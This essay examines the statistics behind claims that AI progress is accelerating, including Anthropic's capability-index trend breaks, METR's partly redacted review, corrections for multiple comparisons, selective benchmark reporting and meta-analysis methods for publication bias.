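Much of the dispute is about how to interpret Claude Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, a jump equal to about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, which came later, was only 1 point above the line, within the error bars.

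These released models are consistent with Anthropic making a single jump in level, perhaps because Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, while progress otherwise continued at the old rate. They fit a change in slope about as well, since a trend that sped up in October 2025 would also have been about 6 points above the old line by the following March. The table gives the frontier's height above the old trend, assuming an old rate of 15 points a year, and shows why later models were needed to distinguish the two explanations.

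| Explanation | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 6 points, then the old slope | 6 | 6 |
| Slope rises to 29 in October 2025, no jump | 6 | 14 |
| Jump of 6 points in March, then 1.63 times the old slope | 6 | 11.5 |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, known as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Their scores are too high to fit a single jump followed by a return to the earlier rate of progress. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue for a step at Mythos and no other change, but the internal models rule that out.

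They don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change in slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well. In the table, this fit differs from a pure slope change by only 2.5 points in October, a gap that is hard to detect with three new models. dprkay also points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and differ from them by less than 2 points, so they may be versions of the same underlying systems, which would make them less informative than separate models.

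Inconsistent dating can also make the newest models look further ahead than they are. This happens if analysts date older models by their release and unreleased models by the end of training. At 15 points a year, a two-month difference amounts to 2.5 points, as much as the gap between the two explanations.

Mythos Preview stands out more in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build attacks on software, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. This supports a real jump in cybersecurity, but one model above a trend can't show that later models will arrive faster.

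### One frontier, two companies

For the industry as a whole, the evidence for a second break is weaker. Record-holding reasoning models in Epoch AI's September data gained about 12.7 points a year up to October 2025 and 17.4 a year from then to June 2026, a ratio of 1.4. METR found the same ratio when it added other developers' models. But with seven record-holders before the break and six after it, a Chow test gives an $F$ of only 1.8 and a p-value of 0.22, even with the break date fixed in advance. A single straight line therefore still describes the data adequately. TasteVal's compute multiplier does break in December 2025, but it measures the narrower skill of designing machine-learning experiments.

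In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), added after METR's report, nostalgebraist offers one explanation for both breaks. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and led the field for a while, so the industry's trend largely reflected OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the frontier isn't moving at four times its original rate. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

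OpenAI's speed-up is clear in Epoch AI's data. Its best score rose by less than 3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024, and then by 7.6 points with o1-mini five weeks later. Anthropic's speed-up is less clear. Its record-holding models gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025. The five from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 gained about 18 points a year, but only 14 without Fable 5, so the speed-up depends heavily on that one model in the public data to August 2026.

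Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also scored 7.5 points higher than its predecessor in February 2025, which looks much like OpenAI's jump. If the same cause explains both companies' breaks, the jump took five months to reach Anthropic, while the steeper slope took more than a year. Anthropic could have scaled up reinforcement learning slowly, which would explain the longer delay, but the delay still makes the two companies' breaks less similar.

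Average growth across several companies can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI's revenue grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's grew 10-fold. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic made up a larger share of it. An index that follows whichever company leads can speed up for the same reason.

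METR also acknowledges that its baseline may be unusual. Infobae reports that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been abnormally slow, which would inflate the ratio. If Anthropic's normal pace were 18 points a year instead of 15, the current 29 would be a 1.6-fold speed-up. The current pace would be the same, but there would be less acceleration to attribute to AI assistance.

### The cause and the missing evidence

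A break test can show that a trend changed, but not why. METR estimates that AI itself accounts for most of Anthropic's current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If the estimate is right, a 1.9-fold speed-up would have been only about 1.2-fold without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It also thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation of how the break began could still be right.

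Part of the evidence comes from informal polls, in which employees using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, on average. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a programmer who finishes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to run. METR was told that AI mainly assists human researchers and makes few contributions entirely alone.

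Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The public case therefore relies on the AECI, although the AECI wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusions. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. That evidence could as easily support a larger speed-up as give reasons for doubt.

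Public and private figures can be compared in only one case. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so "about two" would have been a fairer description than "not yet two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

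The factor of two had practical consequences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that ties its safeguards to an estimated speed-up needs to decide in advance what to do when the estimate is 1.97 and the interval extends well below and well above two.

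Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing within weeks.

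### Slower growth on real work

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define and verify. Infobae reports that METR cautions that an index of such tasks may overstate real improvement. Everyday research is messier because goals change, tasks depend on other people's work, and colleagues disagree about whether a result is good.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that progress is much slower in real use, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google about the work their staff give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Naam concludes that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

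Naam's comparison deserves weight because it uses ordinary work instead of a test suite. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and employees choose which tasks to hand over. As models improve, people probably give them vaguer and harder jobs of the same length, which would hold the measured horizon down even if the models were improving quickly. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would avoid this problem. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the speed-up.

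Part of the gap could come from using an 80% success threshold. In METR's formula, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by $e^{1.39/\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If $\beta$ stays the same, both horizons grow at the same rate. But suppose a new model sometimes succeeds on very long tasks and still fails on some short ones, so that $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.6. If its 50% horizon is four times as long as its predecessor's, its 80% horizon is only 1.6 times as long. A developer that wants to know what a model might occasionally manage would follow the 50% trend, while an employer deciding what to delegate would care more about the slower 80% trend.

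## Which jumps get reported

A break test limits false positives on a single curve, but researchers look at hundreds of curves and mostly write about the ones that bend. This inflates both the number and size of reported jumps, even when every analyst runs the test correctly.

### Ten false jumps in 200 tasks

Suppose models improve smoothly on all 200 tasks in a benchmark suite. An analyst who tests each task for a jump at the 5% level should expect about ten false positives (200 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the number will usually fall between 4 and 16, and the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 25,000. If a paper showed only the graphs for ten such tasks, they would look like strong evidence that abilities appear suddenly.

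The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each task here would need p < 0.00025. That keeps the chance of even one false jump below 5%, but it discards many real jumps. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a milder standard, which limits the expected share of false results among those reported. The analyst ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05k/m$, and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose ten tests give five p-values below 0.05: 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. The limits for these ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the first three results pass, while Bonferroni's limit of 0.005 for every test would keep only the first.

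For the next table, we assume that 20 of the 200 tasks have a real jump of three standard errors and that the other 180 have smooth trends.

| Rule | p-value needed | False jumps expected | Real jumps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 9 | 17 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 0.0026 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00025 | 0.05 | 5 |

The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can determine whether there are any significant results to report. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI assistants anticipate users' needs, compares one of its scores with six existing benchmarks across 16 models. Three of the six correlations were significant without a correction and remained so under Benjamini–Hochberg, but none were significant under Holm's method, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni.

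According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, a correction also has to cover every comparison the analyst made, including the unreported ones. Someone who looks through 200 plots and tests only the 12 that seem to jump has searched 200 tasks. Dividing 0.05 by 12 instead of 200 would set the Bonferroni limit at 0.0042 instead of 0.00025, about 17 times too lenient.

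### When tasks share the same models

Results on tasks in one suite aren't independent, because the same few models attempt all of them. If the largest model had unusually good training data, its scores may stand out on dozens of tasks.

In an extreme case, the 200 tasks form ten groups of 20, and all the tasks in a group give the same test result. The analyst will still find ten false jumps on average, but now has a 60% chance of finding none and otherwise finds at least twenty. Twenty tasks that all jump at the same model may therefore amount to little more than one observation.

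Bonferroni remains valid however the tasks are correlated, but it becomes stricter than necessary. In this example, dividing by 10 would be enough. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive correlation. For other kinds of correlation, it offers a stricter version, which lowers the limits about 5.9-fold for 200 tests. Both guarantees hold only on average over many analyses. With the ten groups, Benjamini–Hochberg would report nothing 95% of the time and at least twenty false jumps the other 5%.

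### Sorting BIG-bench by eye

Wei and colleagues classified BIG-bench tasks by hand, without a significance test. Two of them went through all 210 tasks together and called a task emergent if scores stayed near random up to some scale and then rose well above random. They listed 67 emergent tasks, 58 on which scores improved smoothly and 45 on which no model beat guessing. The other 40 fit none of these categories, for example because scores fell with scale. The researchers acknowledged that "near-random" is subjective and published every classification.

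Neither correction can be applied to judgements without p-values. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole list, because about one task in three would have to be a false positive. Individual entries are less certain, and one of them, the logical-arguments task, has only 32 questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* re-examined four of the emergent BIG-bench tasks and excluded one, figure-of-speech detection, because its test set was too small and its scores varied too much. The other three showed a tipping point.

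Most lists of emergent abilities omit the number of tasks checked. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refers readers to a list of 137 emergent abilities. That number would be striking if researchers had checked 200 tasks, but much less so if they had checked several thousand.

Wei and colleagues also checked which kinds of task were most often emergent. Analogical reasoning was among the highest, but most BIG-bench keywords cover fewer than 20 tasks, and small groups easily produce extreme percentages by chance. The team sensibly concluded there was no clear pattern.

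### Choices that let a jump appear

Even for a single task, an analyst can draw the curve in many ways, and the choice of metric is one of several that can create or hide a jump.

**Model family.** Fourteen BIG-bench tasks are emergent in the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM but not in GPT-3 or LaMDA, although the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models have more parameters and used more training compute. An analyst could therefore show a jump or no jump on these tasks by choosing the family. Testing several families also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to jump by chance. On 32 four-option questions, a model that guesses will get at least 13 right about 4% of the time. If the largest models in three families all guess, there is an 11% chance that at least one of them will score that high.

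Google DeepMind's two largest Chinchilla models differ tenfold in parameters but 66-fold in training compute. The gap between them takes up 45% of a logarithmic axis for parameters and 64% of one for compute, so the same rise in MMLU scores looks somewhat steeper when plotted against parameters. Neither plot has a model between the two.

Ho and colleagues estimated that progress sped up 1.95-fold, using data from 2023 onwards. They warned that choosing this start date added a risk of overfitting, and repeated the analysis with earlier models included. They still found a speed-up, but the estimate fell to about 1.7-fold.

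People tend to stop looking for a jump once they have found one, but a flat curve always leaves open the possibility that a larger model will produce one. Only 25 BIG-bench tasks were emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and PaLM's results added another 42. Repeatedly testing a progress trend also makes a false positive more likely. When the average of a series of independent measurements is tested at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%.

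Two metrics, three families, two axes and three start dates already give 36 versions of the analysis. If the versions were independent and each had a 5% false positive rate, there would be an 84% chance of a false jump in at least one. They overlap heavily, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. An analyst acting in good faith can end up reporting a false jump by trying another version when the first looks unconvincing and stopping when one looks good.

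### Why the largest jump shrinks

The largest measured jump is probably partly due to luck. Suppose the gain from the second-largest model to the largest averages 10 points over 200 tasks. The true gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest measured gain will be about 29 points on average, but the true gain on that task will be only about 20. A second test of the same models on that task will therefore usually show a smaller jump.

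Requiring statistical significance also exaggerates the size of reported jumps, particularly in short series. In the earlier example of a 5-point jump with three scores on each side, the estimated jump has to exceed 6.7 points to be significant. Every significant estimate of an increase is therefore too high, and these estimates average 8.9 points. With twelve scores on each side, the average falls to 5.4. Even real jumps reported from short series will probably look smaller when measured again.

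### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection in AI evaluation concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Google had ten.

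Singh's team submitted pairs of models to the live site to see how much a developer could gain this way. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a competing developer. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect. LMArena argues that the gap between the two identical copies is ordinary noise because their intervals overlap. It estimates that 50 private tests and 3,000 votes give a boost of about 11 points, and says this boost disappears as new votes come in. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest a larger boost, but they report it as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.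 LMArena also objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ.

New votes remove the luck in a score, as LMArena says, but not the advantage of choosing the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the most capable one. A progress chart that records scores on release day would also keep the early luck, so a developer that goes from testing one private version to testing 27 can create a small level jump without building a better model. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

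### Which scores developers publish

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected 231 benchmarks from the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most popular, the maths test AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements analysed. This fragmentation makes it hard to follow one test across many models, though it doesn't prove that developers hide bad results.

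A missing score can have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came without MMLU scores, probably in part because the best models already score close to the maximum. It adds that developers may also leave out benchmarks because of cost or positioning, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies.

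*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) deletes known scores to estimate how much selective omission could matter. When a random quarter of the scores remained, the 30 models moved an average of 3.7 places from their ranking on the full data. The average was 5.0 places when high scores were more likely to remain, and 6.6 when low scores were more likely to remain. Missing data alone therefore caused much of the movement, and selection increased it.

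Independent testing would help, but it is rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Most results (96.5%) lacked some of the basic information needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or sampling settings.

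The gap between self-reported and independent scores can be large enough to look like progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test, the highest score a developer has reported for its own model is 80.0%, while the best independent result from the company Scale is roughly 59–61%, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). The two figures may come from different models and different supporting software, so the difference between them isn't a measure of exaggeration. But a chart that switched from independent to self-reported scores would show a jump of about 20 points.

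Ho and colleagues tested for such a bias and found little. They compared recent benchmarks on which a frontier developer had reported at least one result with others on which none had. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, equal to about a sixth of a year of progress, and the difference wasn't significant (p between 0.1 and 0.37, depending on the anchor). This is evidence against large distortions in the index, but with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate one. It also compared average levels rather than the shape of the trend.

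Researchers can also inflate a jump by comparing a new method with a weak version of an old one. In graph machine learning, which deals with networks such as molecules, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of papers gave at least one method a score significantly worse than another paper had already recorded for it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts that Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers reporting gains in reasoning from reinforcement learning, and found that the scores before training were far too low.

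### A systematic search for past jumps

One remedy is to choose a set of trends, apply the same rule to each and report the ones without jumps as well. AI Impacts came closest to this in its study of past technologies. It measured each jump by how many years early the new level arrived:

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{old}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}})$$

Here $r$ is the previous rate of progress. If a score has been rising by 2 points a year and gains 11 points in half a year, it has made 5.5 years of progress in half a year. It is therefore 5 years ahead of trend, which is below the 10-year minimum for a discontinuity. If the analyst had estimated the previous rate as 1 point a year, the same gain would be 10.5 years ahead and would count.

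The researchers used their judgement to choose which stretch of data defined the previous rate and whether to treat that data as linear or exponential. These choices can greatly affect the number of jumps found. Two measures of the size of British warships contain 17 jumps between them if the trend is treated as linear or exponential, but none if it is treated as hyperbolic. The researchers therefore also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend.

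| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

More than three-quarters of the jumps failed the robustness check. The 14 that were both large and robust came from only ten events, because one invention can affect several related trends. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of even 10 years. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet appeared in 2012, though only two years of earlier data were available.

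AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so its 12 trends out of 38 are a poor base rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that the researchers collected around 90 suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching online for images of abrupt graphs. They then chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. They had no formal selection procedure and expected the sample to be heavily skewed towards large jumps. They describe the result as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur, though they may also have missed jumps in trends they examined only over short periods.

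The rate per observation, 1.4% of new data points, is also hard to apply to AI, because many of the historical records stood for years, while AI records now last weeks or months. Applied anyway, it would give a 25% chance of at least one large, robust jump in 20 frontier releases. The jumps that people debate in AI are also much smaller, at about nine months of progress for the first reasoning models and five for Claude Mythos Preview. A study that counts only jumps of at least ten years gives almost no information about how often jumps of a few months occur.

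### Naming the date in advance

Researchers developed preregistration partly to counter publication bias (*Dead Science Walking*, 2026). When they preregister a study, they publish their plan before seeing the results. For a break test, the plan should fix the scale, the rule for choosing models, the test, the proposed break date and the date data collection ends. It should also give the number of other trends the analyst will examine.

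Fixing the date also makes the test more powerful, as the two p-values for TasteVal's performance multiplier showed. But nobody knows the release dates of future models, so a plan may have to name an event instead, such as a developer's first model with ten times the training compute of its predecessor.

Preregistration can't do much for data that everyone has already seen. An analyst who registers a test today for a break in April 2024 already knows what the curve looks like. An honest plan would cover only models released after its publication, for example by stating what the old and new trends each predict for the next ten models that set a record. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their framework for reporting evaluations, but their tool leaves such plans to separate registries, because it collects only information that published documents are likely to contain.

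Null results also need a place to be published. With a Registered Report, a journal agrees to publish a study whatever the results. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose the format for riskier hypotheses, but it is still large enough to take seriously. The same article cites a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids, in which 93% of the papers claimed to beat standard methods and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

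Suppose 40 groups each test a different steady trend, and two find a break at the 5% level, which is the number expected by chance. If only those two publish, readers see two breaks in two studies instead of two in 40. Statistical methods can estimate how many studies are missing, but a public register of planned tests would remove much of the guesswork. Each null result should also come with an estimate of the test's power.

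## Combining studies by meta-regression

A meta-analysis averages the estimates from many studies, and a meta-regression is also used to explain why those estimates differ. Nobody seems to have published a meta-regression of emergence or threshold claims about language models. The nearest attempts pool results on robots, political persuasion and algorithmic progress, and they have problems that a meta-regression of threshold claims would also have.

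### Pooling five estimates

Suppose five studies estimate how much AI progress sped up after a certain date. Each reports the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new rate to the old one, so 0 means no change and 0.69 means the rate doubled.

| Study | Log ratio | Standard error | Speed-up | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 times | 52% | 31% |
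| 2 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.5 times | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.8 times | 13% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 2.0 times | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.40 | 3.0 times | 3% | 8% |

The standard model for such data is

$$y_i = x_i\beta + u_i + e_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the estimate from study $i$, and $x_i$ lists the study's features, such as the kind of benchmark it used. The coefficients $\beta$ measure how much the estimate changes with each feature. The sampling error $e_i$ has variance $s_i^2$, which the study reports. The term $u_i$ is a real difference between study $i$ and others with the same features, and $\tau^2$ is its variance. Each study's weight $w_i$ is 1 divided by its total variance.

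Fixed-effect pooling assumes that all five studies measure the same speed-up, so $\tau^2$ is zero. The weighted average log speed-up is then 0.37, which is a speed-up of 1.45 times (95% interval 1.26 to 1.67). Study 1 gets more than half the weight.

The statistic $Q$ checks that assumption. It squares each study's distance from the pooled value, divides by the study's variance and adds up the results. With sampling error alone, $Q$ would average 4, one less than the number of studies. Here it is 9.3 (p = 0.053). $I^2$ turns the excess into a share, $(9.3-4)/9.3$, or 57%, which estimates how much of the variation between the results is real. The usual estimate of $\tau^2$ also starts from the excess:

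$$\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2/\sum w_i} = \frac{5.33}{124.4} \approx 0.043$$

Here $k$ is the number of studies and the weights are the fixed-effect weights. The square root of the between-study variance, $\tau$, is 0.21, so a typical study's true speed-up differs from the average by a factor of about 1.2.

Random-effects pooling adds this $\tau^2$ to every study's variance, which evens out the weights. The average rises to 0.48, a speed-up of 1.62 times, with an interval of 1.26 to 2.08. A correction for the small number of studies widens the interval to between 1.1 and 2.3. This interval is only for the average, and the true speed-up in a sixth study could plausibly be from 0.75 to 3.5 times.

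$I^2$ is the proportion of the variation in study estimates that comes from true differences between studies rather than sampling error. It doesn't measure how large those differences are, though people often read it that way. If all five studies halved their standard errors while the true differences stayed the same, $I^2$ would rise from 57% to 84%. With only five studies, the estimate of $I^2$ is also very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 96%, so the data are consistent both with no true differences and with true differences accounting for almost all of the variation.

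### Explaining the differences

Suppose Studies 1 and 2 used tests of knowledge and the other three used coding tests. A meta-regression with the kind of test as its only predictor gives a speed-up of 1.3 times for knowledge and 2.0 times for coding. The remaining $Q$ is 2.5, below the 3 expected from sampling error alone, so the kind of test seems to explain all the real variation.

With only five studies, a feature can easily seem to explain differences in the estimates by chance. If two of the studies share a meaningless feature, there is a one in ten chance that they also have the two lowest estimates, and an analyst can usually think of more than ten features.

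*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the persuasiveness of language models with that of people. Its combined meta-regression includes the language model used, the design of the conversation and the topic, and explains 82% of the variation between studies, but it uses only 12 estimates. In an ordinary regression with 12 data points, five random features would explain 45% of the variance on average. The 82% therefore describes the fit to those 12 results and gives forecasters little basis for predicting the result of a new study.

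### Corrections for missing studies

In the invented example, the least precise studies report the largest speed-ups. Selecting for significance would produce this pattern, since it inflates imprecise estimates most. A funnel plot shows this by plotting each estimate against its standard error. Without selection, the points should form a symmetrical funnel that narrows towards the most precise studies. A gap where small studies with weak results should be suggests that some went unreported.

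Egger's test measures the asymmetry by regressing the estimates on their standard errors, with more weight on precise studies. The slope here is 3.3, with a standard error of 1.1 (p = 0.003). The precision-effect test (PET) uses the intercept of the same line, which predicts the result of a perfectly precise study. The intercept is −0.11, or 0.90 times the old rate, so this estimate shows no speed-up.

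But the intercept is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 1.26 times if the reported standard errors are exactly right, and from about 0.5 to 1.6 with a small-sample correction. It is also an extrapolation, since even the most precise study found a speed-up of 1.2 times.

A variant called PEESE replaces the standard error with its square, on the grounds that selection hardly affects precise studies but badly distorts imprecise ones. It gives an estimate of 1.21 times, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.46. The usual procedure, PET-PEESE, uses the PEESE result if the PET intercept is significantly above zero and the PET result otherwise. Here it uses the PET result, which shows no acceleration, while random-effects pooling of the same five numbers gives 1.62 times.

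A p-curve uses only the significant results. If there were no effect, significant p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, but a real effect pushes them towards zero. All five studies have significant results, and four have p-values below 0.025. With no effect, at least four out of five would fall that low 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a real speed-up. Steady acceleration also produces tiny p-values in a break test, so a p-curve can't show that the trend broke.

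Selection models estimate how the chance of publication depends on a study's result. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, propose two ways to do this. One compares published studies with systematic replications. The other uses only the published studies. Without selection, imprecise estimates should be distributed like precise ones but with more scatter, so a shortage of results just below the significance threshold indicates how many are missing.

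Once the analyst knows these probabilities, Andrews and Kasy's method corrects each estimate so that it is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose journals publish only results at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction. Study 1's estimate, at 2.0 standard errors, falls from 0.2 to almost exactly 0, because results that barely pass the cutoff are typical of what gets published when the true effect is zero. Study 3's estimate, at 3.0 standard errors, falls only from 0.60 to 0.54.

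| Method | Few studies | True effects vary a lot | Effect really depends on study size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnel plot, Egger's test | Chance gaps look like missing studies | Scatter can hide or imitate asymmetry | Reports bias that isn't there |
| PET-PEESE | Intercept is very imprecise | Can be far off in either direction | Removes part of a real effect |
| p-curve | One or two p-values decide the shape | Overstates the average effect across all studies | Less affected, as it doesn't compare large and small studies |
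| Selection model | Can't pin down publication probabilities | Depends on the assumed spread of true effects | Misleading if it assumes effect and precision are unrelated |

The last column matters most for the example. If the two precise studies tested knowledge and the rest tested coding, a real speed-up in both skills with no missing studies fits the data about as well as no speed-up with heavy selection. More studies of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations. An analyst would need precise studies of coding or imprecise studies of knowledge.

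Ratios of two slopes have a further problem, because chance error in the old slope moves the estimate and its standard error in the same direction. Suppose the new rate is 16 points a year and the old one is 8, each measured with a standard error of 2. If the old rate comes out at 6 by chance, the log ratio is 0.98 with a standard error of 0.36. If it comes out at 10, the log ratio is 0.47 with a standard error of 0.24. Large estimates therefore tend to have large standard errors even if every study is published, and Egger's test would wrongly indicate bias.

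### Standard errors that mislead

All these methods rely on reported standard errors, which some AI studies omit. Ho and colleagues report their 1.95-fold acceleration without one, so a meta-analyst would have to calculate one from their data. If a study reports an interval, dividing its width on a log scale by the right constant (3.29 for a 90% interval) recovers the standard error. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times, for example, implies a standard error of about 0.26 on the log scale.

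A wrong standard error can do more damage than a missing one. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 asked how developers should divide training compute between a larger model and more text. One of its three methods fitted the loss $L$ as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The best model size then grows with compute raised to the power $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The study put $a$ between 0.454 and 0.455.

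Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They got 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. A confidence interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's lead researchers later confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too early. The same thing happened on every bootstrap sample, so the results barely moved from their starting values and looked extremely precise.

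Weighting the two values by precision in a meta-analysis would have given the faulty one about 2,000 times the weight of the corrected one. A random-effects model with a $\tau$ of 0.03 would reduce the imbalance, but the faulty estimate would still get 58% of the weight. The difference matters in practice because the original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter and the corrected one about 20. DeepMind's other two methods also gave about 20, the ratio it used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis under various changes and found that its main guidance still held.

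Even a correctly computed standard error can leave out much of the uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of scaling data by the standard method, which starts a search from many points and keeps the best result. They then looked for other curves that fitted at least as well and extrapolated them to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

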